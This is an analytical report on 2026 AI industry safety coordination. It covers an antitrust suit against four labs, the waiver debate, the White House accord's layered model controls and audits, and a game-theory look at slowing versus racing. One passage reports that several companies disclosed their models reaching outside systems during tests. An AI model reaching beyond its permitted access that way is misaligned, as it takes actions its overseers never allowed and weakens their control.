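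The fear of lawsuits proved justified on 18 September, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and contains no internal documents. It treats Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. It does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake.

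The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several executives thought it would be a good idea. On 29 September OpenAI announced a set of products meant to make AI more capable and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which one would not expect from a company that had agreed to slow down. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because executives who want the government to permit coordination have to argue for it, and their public statements may be cited in a complaint.

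### Do the companies need a waiver?

Section 1 would not apply to a company that followed Huang's September advice and paused by itself, because it would be making no agreement with its competitors. But Huang's advice does not address Amodei's concern that a company pausing alone would achieve little.

Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, though many would welcome government guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

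Guidance would help with joint testing or the exchange of research on safeguards, but much less with an agreement on pace. Companies can learn from it what federal officials intend to do, but it does not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing, and consumers already have. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

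AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics on both the left and the right doubt that safety is the real purpose. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks without waiting for better leadership in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

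Ferguson's argument is weak because the two requests are compatible. A company that wants a binding law but expects Congress to take years has good reason to ask for a waiver in the meantime. Obtaining the waiver and then lobbying against the law would be more suspicious.

A better argument for calling the request a ruse is that the leading developers might profit from a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. A frontier model is very expensive to train and loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one. If every company slowed down, each model would earn money for longer.

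The companies' aims would be easier to judge from the breadth of the waiver than from the fact that they asked for one. A cartel would gain much more from a general exemption than from permission to discuss a short list of dangerous capabilities with officials present and a published record. Amodei's public request was narrow, while Law360 describes a broad one. If Anthropic was among the companies behind the broad request, Hanley and Rao's suspicion becomes much more plausible.

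### The White House accord

The agreement that the companies did sign began with Zuckerberg, one of the men who had refused to slow down. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that he got the idea for an industry pact from talking to Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, when they sat together at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Citing *Politico*, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text.

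Executives agreed to it over lunch at the White House on 29 September. Trump published it that evening as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The title refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out, because Trump prefers that name for the technology. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
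2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

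The accord sets no penalties or deadlines. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law.

The companies had shared reasons to sign an agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, with Anthropic reporting four such cases. The congressional elections were five weeks away, and the public was worried. An agreement on internal controls also avoided the main antitrust risk, because no company promised to hold back a product.

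Amodei had asked for outside checks on every signer, and the accord includes them in a weaker form. His embedded evaluators could publish their findings, while the accord's auditors report to the company's own board. The accord also omits his central demand, limits on the rate of progress. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which seemed to imply that little more was needed.

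The fourth layer closely resembles the review by independent directors that Zuckerberg had announced for Meta in August. If Amodei had drafted a pact that made Anthropic's practices the industry standard, Sacks would probably have called it regulatory capture. The comparison is not exact, because a voluntary accord cannot keep anyone out of the market, but companies on both sides of the dispute tend to recommend rules they already follow.

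### The argument at the lunch

Just after the executives agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) takes this account from the *Wall Street Journal*, which relied on people familiar with the matter. The executives then went outside and stood shoulder to shoulder behind Trump while he took questions for about half an hour, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

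At the White House, the leaders appeared united in front of the cameras but quarrelled in private. If the account is accurate, the unity was staged and at least some of the objection to Amodei's warnings is real, because leaders feuding only for show would have quarrelled in public and got on well in private.

The lunch was not entirely private, however. The House Speaker and the commerce secretary attended, and the executives had reason to want to impress them. Somebody also told a newspaper about the exchange, perhaps to make Amodei look isolated. The account gives no reason for the others' objections. Huang may think the warnings are false or bad for business, and either view would have given him reason to complain to Amodei.

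### What the signatories have done since

In early October Trump set up a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. It met representatives of the six companies on 3 December, the day Huang testified to the Senate. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

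| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Nine weeks after the signing, the main public result was a timetable. This improves on the original text, because anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

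Some of the companies will find the deadlines easy to meet. Anthropic had already promised access to outside evaluators, and Zuckerberg had said in September that Meta used them in several areas. It is less certain how independent the auditors will be. Each company hires its own, so Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the company they are checking applies here too. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, which could provide a stronger check if it had real powers.

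Ferguson, who doubted the companies' sincerity, is a vice chair of the task force. He is therefore helping to supervise promises that he cannot enforce through the accord.

### Would friendlier leaders have agreed to more?

A simple example separates the effect of hostility from the other obstacles. Suppose two equally strong companies each choose to slow down or race. Each company that slows makes AI safer, which is worth 3 to both. A company that races while the other slows takes business worth 4 from it.

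| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| Company A races | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Both companies are better off if both slow down than if both race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Trust does not solve this, because even if A is certain that B will slow down, A gets 7 by racing and only 6 by keeping its word. A leader who cared enough about a rival's losses might slow down anyway, but shareholders are unlikely to care that much.

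An agreement would hold if the expected penalty for cheating were more than 1. If the penalty were 5, inspectors would have to catch more than one cheat in five. Without inspectors, no penalty would work. Lawsuits are another obstacle. If each company expected to lose more than 6 to lawsuits over the agreement, neither would sign, however safe it would make them.

Disagreement about the danger is a different problem. If B thinks slowing makes nobody safer, it gets 0 whether both slow or both race. It then gains nothing from even a perfectly enforced agreement, and the slightest loss from delay is a reason to refuse. Zuckerberg's position in September was close to this. More courtesy from Amodei would not have changed it, but stronger evidence of danger might have.

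The companies also have strong financial incentives to keep racing. On the day of the accord, Basu writes, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay may be sincere, but it does not leave OpenAI short of money for the race. Companies and officials also fear that China would catch up during an American slowdown, and better relations among American executives would not remove that fear.

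Verifying a pause is a technical problem that goodwill cannot solve. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country, each able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggered the pause and what ended it. The July signers said the world did not yet have the tools for this. For example, an inspector may be able to see that a data centre is using a lot of electricity without knowing whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

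Hostility probably affected who wrote the accord. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and the administration had spent much of the year in conflict with his company. Zuckerberg and Huang were on much better terms with Trump, so they could propose a text he would sign, and they left out what they opposed. If Amodei had been on equally good terms with the White House, he might have won stronger audits, perhaps with published results. Suspicion from officials such as Sacks and Ferguson also made a waiver harder to get, although most of the Chamber's experts had no quarrel with Anthropic and still opposed an exemption.

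Amodei would have had trouble getting a slowdown even without the disputes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been working together since the summer, and Amodei and Altman agreed in public that companies might need to slow down. The three companies could have set limits for themselves despite Zuckerberg's objections. Yet in late November Amodei was asking Congress to limit the speed of AI development, rather than announcing a limit the three had agreed on.
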